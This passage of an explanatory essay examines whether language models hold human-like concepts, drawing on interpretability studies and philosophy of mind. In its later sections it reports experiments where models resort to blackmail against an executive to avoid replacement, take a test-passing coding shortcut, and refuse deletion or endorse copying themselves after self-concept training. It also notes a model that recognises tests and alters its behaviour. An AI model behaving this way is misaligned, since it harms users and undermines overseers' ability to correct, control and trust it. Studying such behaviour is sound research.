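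ChatGPT didn't apply its categories reliably. It classified a shadow as a concrete entity in one conversation but not in another. In a single session, it said that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then that a flag is physical and not abstract. Köhler and Neuhaus attribute such changes to chance and to small differences in wording. Without a human comparison, it's hard to know how much the shadow example matters, because people might also disagree about it or change their minds. The answers about flags are stronger evidence of unreliability, though "flag" can refer to a piece of cloth in one sentence and a national symbol in the next.

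### Comparisons with brain activity

Ningyu Xu and colleagues also compared Llama's representations with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of 720 kinds of object. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in Llama's representation to predict activity, then tested it on objects left out of the fitting. The predictions were better than chance in many regions, including some that respond especially to faces, places or bodies. In areas that handle the early stages of vision, the map made from people's similarity choices explained more of the activity than Llama's representations did.

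This method is like a probe, except that it predicts brain activity instead of a label. The weighted sum might rely mainly on broad distinctions, such as whether a picture shows an animal or a building, so accurate predictions don't mean that the brain and the model process concepts in the same way.

The choice of method also affects how similar the models and humans appear. Du and colleagues used two methods to test how well the models' maps and the human map matched brain activity. When they compared the distances between objects, GPT-3.5's map did about 60% as well as the human map, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they fitted separate weights for each small region of the brain, GPT-3.5's map did 90% as well, and Gemini's nearly matched the human one. Fitting weights can amplify whichever parts of a map help predict a region, so the higher figures show how much relevant information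 the maps contain. The lower figures show how closely the maps' organisation matches the brain's.

### Similar choices, different organisation

The evidence for and against likeness between models and people partly concerns different distinctions. Most random triplets from THINGS contain objects of very different kinds. If 30 of the 1,854 objects were birds, a random sample of 4.7 million triplets would include about 18 of the 4,060 possible all-bird triplets. A model could therefore match people closely on this task by distinguishing birds from tools and food, even if it did not represent robins as more typical birds than penguins.

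A model can also match the most common human choice without using all the features that people use. In the example with the tomato, the cucumber and the fire engine, a model that went only by whether something is food would always leave out the fire engine. It would agree with 60% of people, the highest score possible, even though it ignored colour. Two people chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time. More triplets of this kind would not show whether the model ever uses colour, but a triplet of three foods, two of them red, would.

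Even a perfect match on every triplet would leave the underlying organisation open. Suppose we rotate the map of the suit, the car and the flamingo by 45 degrees:

| Object | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | −1.06 | 1.06 |
| Flamingo | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The dot products are still 1.5, 0 and 0, so this map predicts the same choices. But each number now mixes being an animal with being manufactured. The usual method excludes this version because it doesn't allow negative numbers. That restriction makes the columns easier to name but doesn't prove that the system uses them. The names aren't simply an artefact of the method, though, since Du and colleagues found no meaningful columns when they applied it to random representations.

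These studies support the claim that language models group everyday objects much as people do, and that some of their activity reflects the same similarities. They give much less support to the claim that models reason with those groupings. Ningyu Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, when writing ordinary text, a model may not use the representations they found. They predicted human judgements from Llama's activity but didn't change that activity to see whether Llama's answers changed.

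## Internal features with human names

A probe can only find a category that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. To look for categories without choosing them in advance, researchers have to break a network's activity into parts and check what each part responds to. Individual units are the obvious parts to use, but most units respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more properties than it has units. On this hypothesis, each property has its own direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units, and the directions overlap slightly.

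### A dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that tries to recover these directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have long since replaced. They ran a large amount of text through Sonnet and recorded $x$, the list of activity values halfway through the network, at each token. From $x$, the autoencoder computes how active each of its features is:

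$$f_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

It then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by that feature's activity:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training leaves Sonnet unchanged and adjusts $w_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to lower the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few tend to be active at a time. The second term includes the length of each direction because otherwise halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt activity.

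The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working ones. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original activity.

Human concepts enter only at the next step, when someone names the features. A researcher ranks texts by how strongly they activate a feature, then looks for what the top ones have in common. A language model can do this too. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features, then use each explanation to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Its predictions were more accurate for the features than for 100 random units.

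### The Golden Gate Bridge

The texts that most strongly activated one feature in the largest dictionary were nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge. To test whether the feature depended on the English name, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activity from text. These results rule out a feature for a particular string of words, but the feature could still be for bridges in general or for San Francisco, because every test item was about a bridge in San Francisco.

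The specificity test addresses those alternatives. Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 passages that activated the feature and rated how well each matched the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Passages that strongly activated the feature consistently matched the label well, while similar bridges and other tourist attractions also activated it more weakly. Because the test used only passages that activated the feature, it couldn't show how many mentions of the bridge the feature missed, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure.

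They then tested whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes. When they fixed its activity at ten times its natural maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz give an example from a version that Anthropic briefly opened to the public. When someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". The researchers had chosen the label using only the texts that activated the feature, so the matching outputs are good evidence for it.

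But the network never reaches ten times the natural maximum by itself, and the result isn't what we would expect from merely strengthening a thought, since a person who can't stop thinking about a bridge doesn't believe she is one. The experiment shows that the direction pushes Sonnet's output towards the bridge, but not that Sonnet relies on the feature at ordinary strength to work out, say, how to get from San Francisco to the other side of the strait.

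Two features for computer code come closer to showing that Sonnet uses a concept. One responded to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers amplified it, Sonnet predicted an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted a faulty program's output as if the fault were not there.

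The other feature responded to the names of functions that add numbers. It was active for a function called "bar" if "bar" added its inputs, but not if it multiplied them. It was also active if "bar" called another function that did the adding, so it wasn't just responding to a nearby plus sign. With the feature amplified, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns a sum. This feature represents what code does and is distinct from the circles and rules of thumb that models use to add.

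### Names that fit the strongest examples

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that when the Golden Gate feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the specificity test if the feature is weakly active much more often than it is strongly active. The label would then correctly describe the feature's strongest responses but not most of its responses.

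Templeton and colleagues were not very worried by this, because the strongest activity has the most effect on the model's output. They had also seen that setting weak activity to zero can make features more specific without making the rebuilt activity much worse. A commenter on the LessWrong post explained why weak activity could still matter. A later feature might add together the Golden Gate feature and one for positive sentiment. Its response to a text in which both are weak would then depend on what weak Golden Gate activity represents, which the label doesn't cover.

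Some weak activity may be what we should expect of a concept, because a weaker response to similar bridges resembles people's judgements of typicality. Other weak responses fit a feature's label badly. A feature that Templeton and colleagues named "transit infrastructure" responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, but it also responds weakly to instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. "Ways through or across something" might be a better name. Testing the feature on text about a bus timetable, which fits only the first name, and a buttonhole, which fits only the second, would help to decide. Reading more of the examples that activate the feature most strongly wouldn't help if both names fit all of them.

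### How the dictionary affects the features

The features also depend on how large a dictionary the researchers choose. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and 11 in the largest, which is called feature splitting. People also have a concept of San Francisco and separate concepts of its districts, so splitting isn't a sign of non-human categories. But because the number of features depends on the dictionary's size, it can't show whether Sonnet has one concept of the city or 11.

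A missing feature also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. The network may also represent a concept by combining features. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together pick out New York City.

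A more serious problem is that the autoencoder can create gaps in a general feature. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for any bridge, and the second is 1 for a landmark in San Francisco. An ordinary bridge produces (1, 0) and the Golden Gate Bridge produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both lists exactly, but they have different penalties, shown here before multiplying by $\lambda$:

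| Directions in the dictionary | Penalty for an ordinary bridge | Penalty for the Golden Gate Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it represents the Golden Gate Bridge with one feature instead of two, which lowers the penalty. In this dictionary, the feature (1, 0) is active for every bridge except the Golden Gate. This exception comes entirely from the autoencoder, because the network's own activity marks the Golden Gate as a bridge too. Anyone who named the feature "bridge" after reading its top examples would have no explanation for the exception, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't class the Golden Gate as a bridge.

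This problem is called absorption, and Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2024 study of it by Chanin and colleagues. One of the proposed remedies they cite comes from Bussmann and colleagues (2025), who train nested dictionaries in which a small set of features has to rebuild the activity without the rest. In the example, if the "bridge" feature had to work alone, staying off for the Golden Gate would raise the squared error from 1 to 2, so responding would give a lower total loss unless $\lambda$ was large.

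Training an autoencoder more than once on the same network can also produce different dictionaries, because each run starts from random values and several dictionaries may have nearly the same loss. A feature that appears in one run but not another may be one of several workable ways to divide up the activity, rather than a part that the network itself uses. Researchers can therefore give more weight to features that recur across runs.

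Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders find features people can name even in networks with random weights. An untrained network still passes on information about which words are in its input, and words occur in patterns. A feature that responds to texts containing "Golden Gate" would be easy to name but could reflect only those patterns. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control, as it is for probes. The Golden Gate feature's response to Chinese, Greek and photographs is much harder to explain this way, because only training could connect such different inputs.

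### Choosing the concept first

Some researchers avoid the naming problem by choosing the concept first. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a method published in *Science* in February 2026 by researchers including Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and Mikhail Belkin. They chose 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, experts, moods, favourite places and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", they gave a model 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that weren't. An algorithm called a recursive feature machine then learned which patterns in the model's activity distinguished the two sets.

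The researchers could strengthen or weaken these patterns while the model wrote. After they strengthened "conspiracy theorist", a model gave a conspiracy theorist's account of the origin of "Blue Marble", the photograph of Earth taken from Apollo 17. When they strengthened "anti-refusal", a model gave instructions for robbing a bank. Radhakrishnan compares the method to fishing with bait for one species, and using an autoencoder to fishing with a big net.

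This method, though, finds only the features researchers choose to look for. Like a probe, it picks up whatever separates the two sets of prompts, which may be broader or narrower than the chosen name. Being able to write like a conspiracy theorist is also different from knowing what one is. An actor could do a perfect impression without being able to explain how a conspiracy theory differs from a well-founded suspicion. In a further experiment, researchers could weaken the pattern and then ask the model to pick out the conspiracy theorist among the characters in a story. If it no longer could, the same pattern would be supporting both imitating a conspiracy theorist and recognizing one.

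### Labels from the model's own vocabulary

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method in which neither a person nor a second model chooses the labels. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity $h$ would shift the network's final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The averages form a table of numbers, $J$. The lens then converts activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

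$$\text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(Jh)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the numbers, and $W$ is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into token scores. Each token therefore gets a direction, and the direction's label is a word that activity along it tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later. A label from an autoencoder, by contrast, is someone's guess about what a set of texts has in common.

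The lens can find words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active in its middle layers and answered 8. When the researchers swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. In 50 similar puzzles, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. They took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the "spider" direction probably didn't just represent the number 8.

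A concept should also be useful for more than one inference. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or its working representation of a number may not match the direction for the number word.

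These experiments are stronger evidence of concepts than the amplified Golden Gate feature, because the changes were at or near ordinary strength and altered particular conclusions. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Other tasks didn't depend on the named directions. When the prompt contained a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model report that the passage was in French. When asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active in both cases, but the model used it only to answer questions. It must use one or more other representations of Spanish to write it.

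### How much of the activity has a name

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for combinations of a few J-lens directions, about 25 of which are typically active at once. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and its share is small even for a single concept. The researchers recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the remainder into parts inside and outside the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its answer using each part at the same overall strength.

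| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the concept's variation | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens direction for the word | – | 88% |
| Part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% |

So a small part of the activity can have most of the effect on what the model reports. The comparison favours the J-space somewhat, because the researchers chose its directions for their effect on the model's words. But they found a similar difference when they changed the unspoken step in 90 puzzles like the one about the spider. Changing the part inside the J-space produced the intended answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the part outside.

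The other 90% of the activity may still have human names. The J-lens has labels only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that takes a sentence to express may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with autoencoder features and found that only a small fraction lay close to it. The rest were mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. People can describe many features of this kind. For example, some features in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a particular position in a list, whatever the item was.

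Autoencoders cover more of the activity, at least 65% of the variation, but this figure also includes features without human names. It counts every feature that helped to rebuild the activity, and Templeton and colleagues examined only a sample of the millions in their dictionaries. The remaining variation, up to 35%, may be noise or may contain something that the model needs. To test whether the model needs more than the named features, researchers could replace the network's activity with the sum of only those features whose names have passed a specificity test, and see which tasks the model could still do. If it lost an ability, the activity behind that ability would be a good place to look for categories that people don't have.

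Both methods make such categories hard to recognise. The J-lens can describe activity only in words from the model's vocabulary, and at some points in a text its top words make no sense to the researchers. These words may reflect noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that people fail to recognise. An autoencoder can isolate a direction that has no name, but whoever names it will probably choose the human description that best fits the top examples.

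## Belief and emotion: having a concept and falling under it

When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model described itself as the bridge, and nobody believed it. If they amplified a feature for fear and the model said it was afraid, that would be the same kind of evidence, though many people would take the claim more seriously. Both results would show that a direction in the network affects what the model writes, including what it writes about itself.

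A doctor who can describe a measles rash has the concept of measles, but we would look for the rash itself to tell whether she has the disease. Being afraid is harder to distinguish from having the concept of fear, because much of our evidence that other people are afraid is what they say. We trust "I'm terrified" because people rarely learn to say it at the right moments without ever having been terrified. A language model can learn when to write it from the sentences of millions of frightened people. It needs a good concept of fear to predict those sentences, and the better its concept, the more its own text will read like a frightened person's.

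### Vectors for 171 emotions

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.

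The researchers then recorded the model's activity on each story from the 50th token onwards. With $\bar h_e$ for the average activity over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

They also removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors responded to situations as well as words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, and asked for help getting more. Nobody in the conversation expressed any fear. Changing one digit raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which can kill, and the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

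The vectors' activity also changed with the speaker. During the user's message it mostly reflected the user's emotions, and just before the reply it reflected the tone of what the model was about to write. Across eight prompts, activity just before the reply correlated at only 0.11 with activity at the end of the user's message, but at 0.87 with activity during the reply. The model used much the same vectors for whoever was speaking, whether the user, the assistant or a character called Person 1, and a different set for the other party.

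Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stayed active while the speaker talked about something else. Their probe for it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so the researchers didn't trust it. The model may not keep such a representation active and may instead attend to earlier tokens whenever a character's emotion matters.

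### What changed when researchers altered the vectors

The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point rise would turn an even choice into one where the model picks that activity 77% of the time.

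They then tried two situations that tempt the model to misbehave. In the first, it plays a company's email assistant and discovers that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the second, it has to write code that sums a list faster than code that works on all lists can. The numbers in the tests are evenly spaced, so the model can pass by using a formula that fails on other lists. The researchers added or subtracted each vector at 5% of the typical strength of the model's activity. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail or used the shortcut.

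| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail | Coding shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The vectors' effects fit their names. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasant emotions in general don't explain the effect. Adding a lot of "angry" led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. In a coding example with "desperate" added, the model took the shortcut without writing anything that sounded desperate.

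Claude's representation of desperation makes it act as a desperate person might, whereas a doctor's concept of measles doesn't give the doctor a rash. The representation is more like an actor's idea of desperation, which shapes what her character does on stage. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly compare the model to an author writing a character called Claude. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that representations of emotion concepts produce and that resembles the behaviour of a person with an emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could.

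The blackmail transcripts show why we can't tell from a vector's name whose emotion it represents. The "desperate" vector became sharply more active when the model read a message in which the executive, desperate himself, begged a colleague to keep his secret. The vector was also active later, while the model planned its own threat.

Sofroniew and colleagues list other differences from human emotion. People have racing hearts and stress hormones, feel emotions from a single point of view, and usually stay sad for a while after bad news. The researchers add that their method could also produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness. If a hunger vector made Claude write that it wanted lunch, we would conclude that it had a concept of hunger. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

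Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the vectors matter even if, as some people say, all this is just role-play. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever influences the character also influences the code and emails that people receive. This is a good reason to study the vectors, whether or not the model or its character feels anything.

### What a model takes itself to be

Models also have to represent themselves, and "I" is an example of what Yudkowsky called a reflective concept. A person's "I" refers to one living body, but a model's could refer to several things. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested what happens when training determines what "I" refers to. They considered five possibilities: the file of weights, the running process, the whole family of models, the goal the model pursues, and its preferences.

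For each possibility, they produced 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, what changes that thing can survive and when it ends. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness. They then fine-tuned five openly available models on each set and gave the resulting 25 versions multiple-choice scenarios. In one, a maintainer proposes to delete the weights and replace them with others that work equally well. The table shows averages over the five models.

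| "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
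| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

After training, the models refused to end the other things less often in 14 of 20 cases, so they had not simply become more protective of everything. All five self-conceptions also made the models more likely to approve copies of themselves. Before training, they approved an extra copy with no practical benefit 15% of the time. This rose to 24% for the versions that identified with their running process, and to between 42% and 53% for the others.

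Hao and Ho argue that because the dialogues expressed no preferences, the models' new tendencies must come from the logic of the self-conceptions. But the dialogues specified when "I" end, and the models had already been trained on many stories about people who don't want to end. The new training may only have connected that definition to those stories. Either way, the models drew new conclusions from their new idea of themselves, as we would expect if they were using a concept and not just repeating definitions.

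The same original model learned either to say that an identical copy was itself or to deny this, depending on which dialogues it was trained on. Its answer therefore can't have come from inspecting its own nature, and doesn't reveal what the model is. Hao and Ho state that their findings don't imply consciousness, or a self beyond the models' descriptions of one. They also trained each version only once. The choices were all hypothetical, so we don't know whether a model that refused deletion in one of them would try to prevent it in practice.

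### Looking for a marker of truth

A reader needs a concept of belief to follow a story in which Anna wrongly thinks her keys are in the drawer. Zhu and colleagues (cited in Sofroniew and colleagues) found that they could decode beliefs from a model's activity, and that altering this activity changed the model's answers to questions about what people think. Whether the model itself believes anything is a different question, which researchers have tried to answer by looking for an internal marker that distinguishes statements the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false.

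Friedman and Duede review these attempts in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activity to tell true statements from false ones. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on affirmative statements failed to generalise to negated ones. The table gives one way this could happen.

| Statement | True? | True without the "not"? |
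|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | no |

If all of a probe's training examples are like the first two, the answers in the two columns always agree. The probe may then learn to detect whether Paris and France go together, just as a system tested only on decimal numerals may learn to check the last digit instead of detecting evenness.

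Bürger and colleagues later found two directions related to truth, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If a probe gives these directions weights $a$ and $b$, its score is

$$a\tau+b\tau p=\tau(a+bp)$$

A positive score means "true". With $a=1$ and $b=2$, the score is $3\tau$ for affirmative statements and $-\tau$ for negated ones, so the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Only training examples that include negation can push the probe towards the general direction.

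Other results are more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2024 that large models separate true from false statements along a direction that carries over between sets of statements, and that interventions could make a model treat a false statement as true. Friedman and Duede cite 2025 work by Bao and colleagues as further evidence that researchers can overcome the early failures, though they see no consensus yet that models have beliefs. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues described activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activity. In principle, researchers could ask an oracle what another model takes to be true, but a correct answer about, say, where Paris is might come from the oracle's own knowledge.

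Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth, such as what experts generally believe. A probe for belief should also be wrong when the model is wrong. If a model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the probe should classify that claim as true. Researchers usually label their examples by the facts, so high accuracy mostly shows that the probe works where the model and the facts agree. The model's mistakes are a better test of whether the probe detects belief.

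### Whether "belief" is the right word

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* divides the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into two parts. The first is whether they represent the world, and the paper argues that they do, according to each of the main philosophical theories it considers. For example, researchers can read the locations of cities off the internal activity of Llama-2. Representing the world isn't enough for having beliefs, since an atlas also records where cities are and has none. The second part is therefore whether models have stable tendencies to act on what they represent. The paper finds some evidence of this in their behaviour in games, but doesn't consider it decisive.

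The same network can play a generous trader in one conversation and a ruthless one in the next, so a sceptic can argue that any goals belong to the roles. Some variation is compatible with having desires, since people also behave differently at work and at home. But we would want to see the same aim persist across roles before attributing a desire to the model and not just to a role.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing some mental states to models. They adopt an account from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which believing that it is raining means having an internal state with that content that plays the right part in producing behaviour. They call this account undemanding because it doesn't require consciousness. They also reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. We can explain why someone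 reached for an umbrella by what happened in her neurons, and it may still be true that she believed it was raining.

One objection is that this makes the conclusion trivial, since almost anything has beliefs if we define belief thinly enough. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that Fodor's account picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. A harder problem is how people will understand the word "belief". People who hear that a chatbot believes they are in danger may assume that it is worried about them, which the thin definition doesn't imply. Grzankowski and colleagues also treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as some evidence about what "belief" means. But people attribute feelings to chatbots too, so we can't use this readiness to decide which attributions to accept.

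Friedman and Duede doubt that evidence from inside a model can identify beliefs unless the model's behaviour is also tested in many settings. They consider Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for internal states to count as beliefs: the states should usually be accurate, fit together, work across many subjects and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet these conditions and still be what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything she says in court around that, without believing it. We could find out whether she believes it by asking her over dinner, or by seeing whether she would trust the client with her savings. To test a model in a similar way, they suggest varying the instructions, the prompt, the earlier conversation and the tools it can use.

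But behaviour can also hide the internal state behind it. The model that took the coding shortcut under the influence of "desperate" wrote nothing to suggest it. In the blackmail experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Testing a model in more settings doesn't help much if it behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, so the obvious compromise is to combine them with behavioural tests. Researchers could track a truth marker for one claim while the model argues a case, answers an exam question and decides whether to spend a user's money. If the marker changed with the task although the evidence stayed the same, the model would be accepting the claim rather than believing it.

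### Evidence about suffering

Something has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that, on one important view, we can harm a being by frustrating its desires, though the being may also have to be conscious. If desires are enough, a model with even the undemanding kind might have moral status, but if consciousness is also necessary, showing that the model has such desires doesn't settle the question.

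Suffering is a clearer case. A model has to predict memoirs, medical forums and novels, so we would expect it to represent suffering whether or not it can suffer. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any piece of evidence $E$ on the odds that a model suffers:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{it suffers})}{P(E\mid\text{it does not})}$$

If $E$ is the discovery of a representation of suffering, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds hardly change. The discovery isn't evidence against suffering either.

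A model's own reports have a similar weakness. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that training on people's descriptions of experience fully explains these reports. Later training can also change them. Before its training as an assistant, Sonnet 4.5 denied having a strong sense of self-preservation when asked about being withdrawn from service. Afterwards, it said the prospect was unsettling if it had anything like continuous experience. Hao and Ho cite a 2026 study by Chua and colleagues in which training models to claim to be conscious also changed their preferences about being shut down and monitored. A model's objection to being shut down therefore isn't independent support for its claim to be conscious.

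Denials are no more reliable, since developers can train those too. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to hide them while the underlying representations remain.

Better evidence would have to be something we would expect from a model that suffers but not from one that has only read about suffering. Researchers could, for instance, train a model on text with every description of feelings removed. If the model still described unpleasant states of its own, imitation would be a much weaker explanation. But people mention feelings in nearly everything they write, so it would be very hard to remove every mention and still have enough text to train a capable model.

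## What theories of concepts make of the cases

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a pattern of activity that tracks desperation and changes what the model does. Whether this means the model has the concept of desperation depends on what having a concept requires, which philosophers disagree about. An experiment that settles the question under one theory may therefore be nearly irrelevant under another.

### Meaning as a role among other ideas

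Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of postage stamps. They point out that a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. These would still be stamps if people paid for them and attached them to letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, the concept of a stamp gets its meaning mainly from its relations to payment, letters and delivery, rather than from how stamps look.

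A standard example is the equation $F=ma$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use it know little about what forces and masses ultimately are. On this theory, to have the concept of force, a system needs an internal state that interacts in the right way with its states for mass and acceleration. The planetary networks don't clearly meet this condition, because nothing in their training required them to connect force with mass.

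Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations among a model's internal states, not in the text it produces, so it is not enough for a chatbot to connect all three in a sentence. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a mixed case. It uses the word "carry" correctly when it explains addition, but researchers found no carrying step inside the model when it added 36 and 59.

Critics object that relations among words can't connect them to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that learns to use "coconut" correctly by eavesdropping on two people but couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that picking things out is only part of a concept's role, and that some concepts lack that part. Nobody can pick out a perpetual motion machine, because there can't be one. People also had a concept of water before they knew that it was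 H₂O, and the discovery enriched it. On this view, the octopus has only part of the concept of a coconut.

This answers the octopus case well, but if a system can have part of a concept, the theory must specify which missing relations matter. Otherwise, almost any network would have a little of almost any concept.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might be enough to learn concepts from. Human concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to work back to them, just as someone could build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Such a learner can still fall short. The orbit network predicted the planets' positions well but not the force on them.

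### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that the arthritis in her knee has spread to her thigh. She is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. The philosopher Tyler Burge used a case like this in 1979 to argue that the patient still has the concept of arthritis. When the doctor corrects her, she accepts that she was wrong about arthritis and doesn't insist that she meant something else. According to social externalism, what her concept applies to depends partly on how other people, especially experts, use the word.

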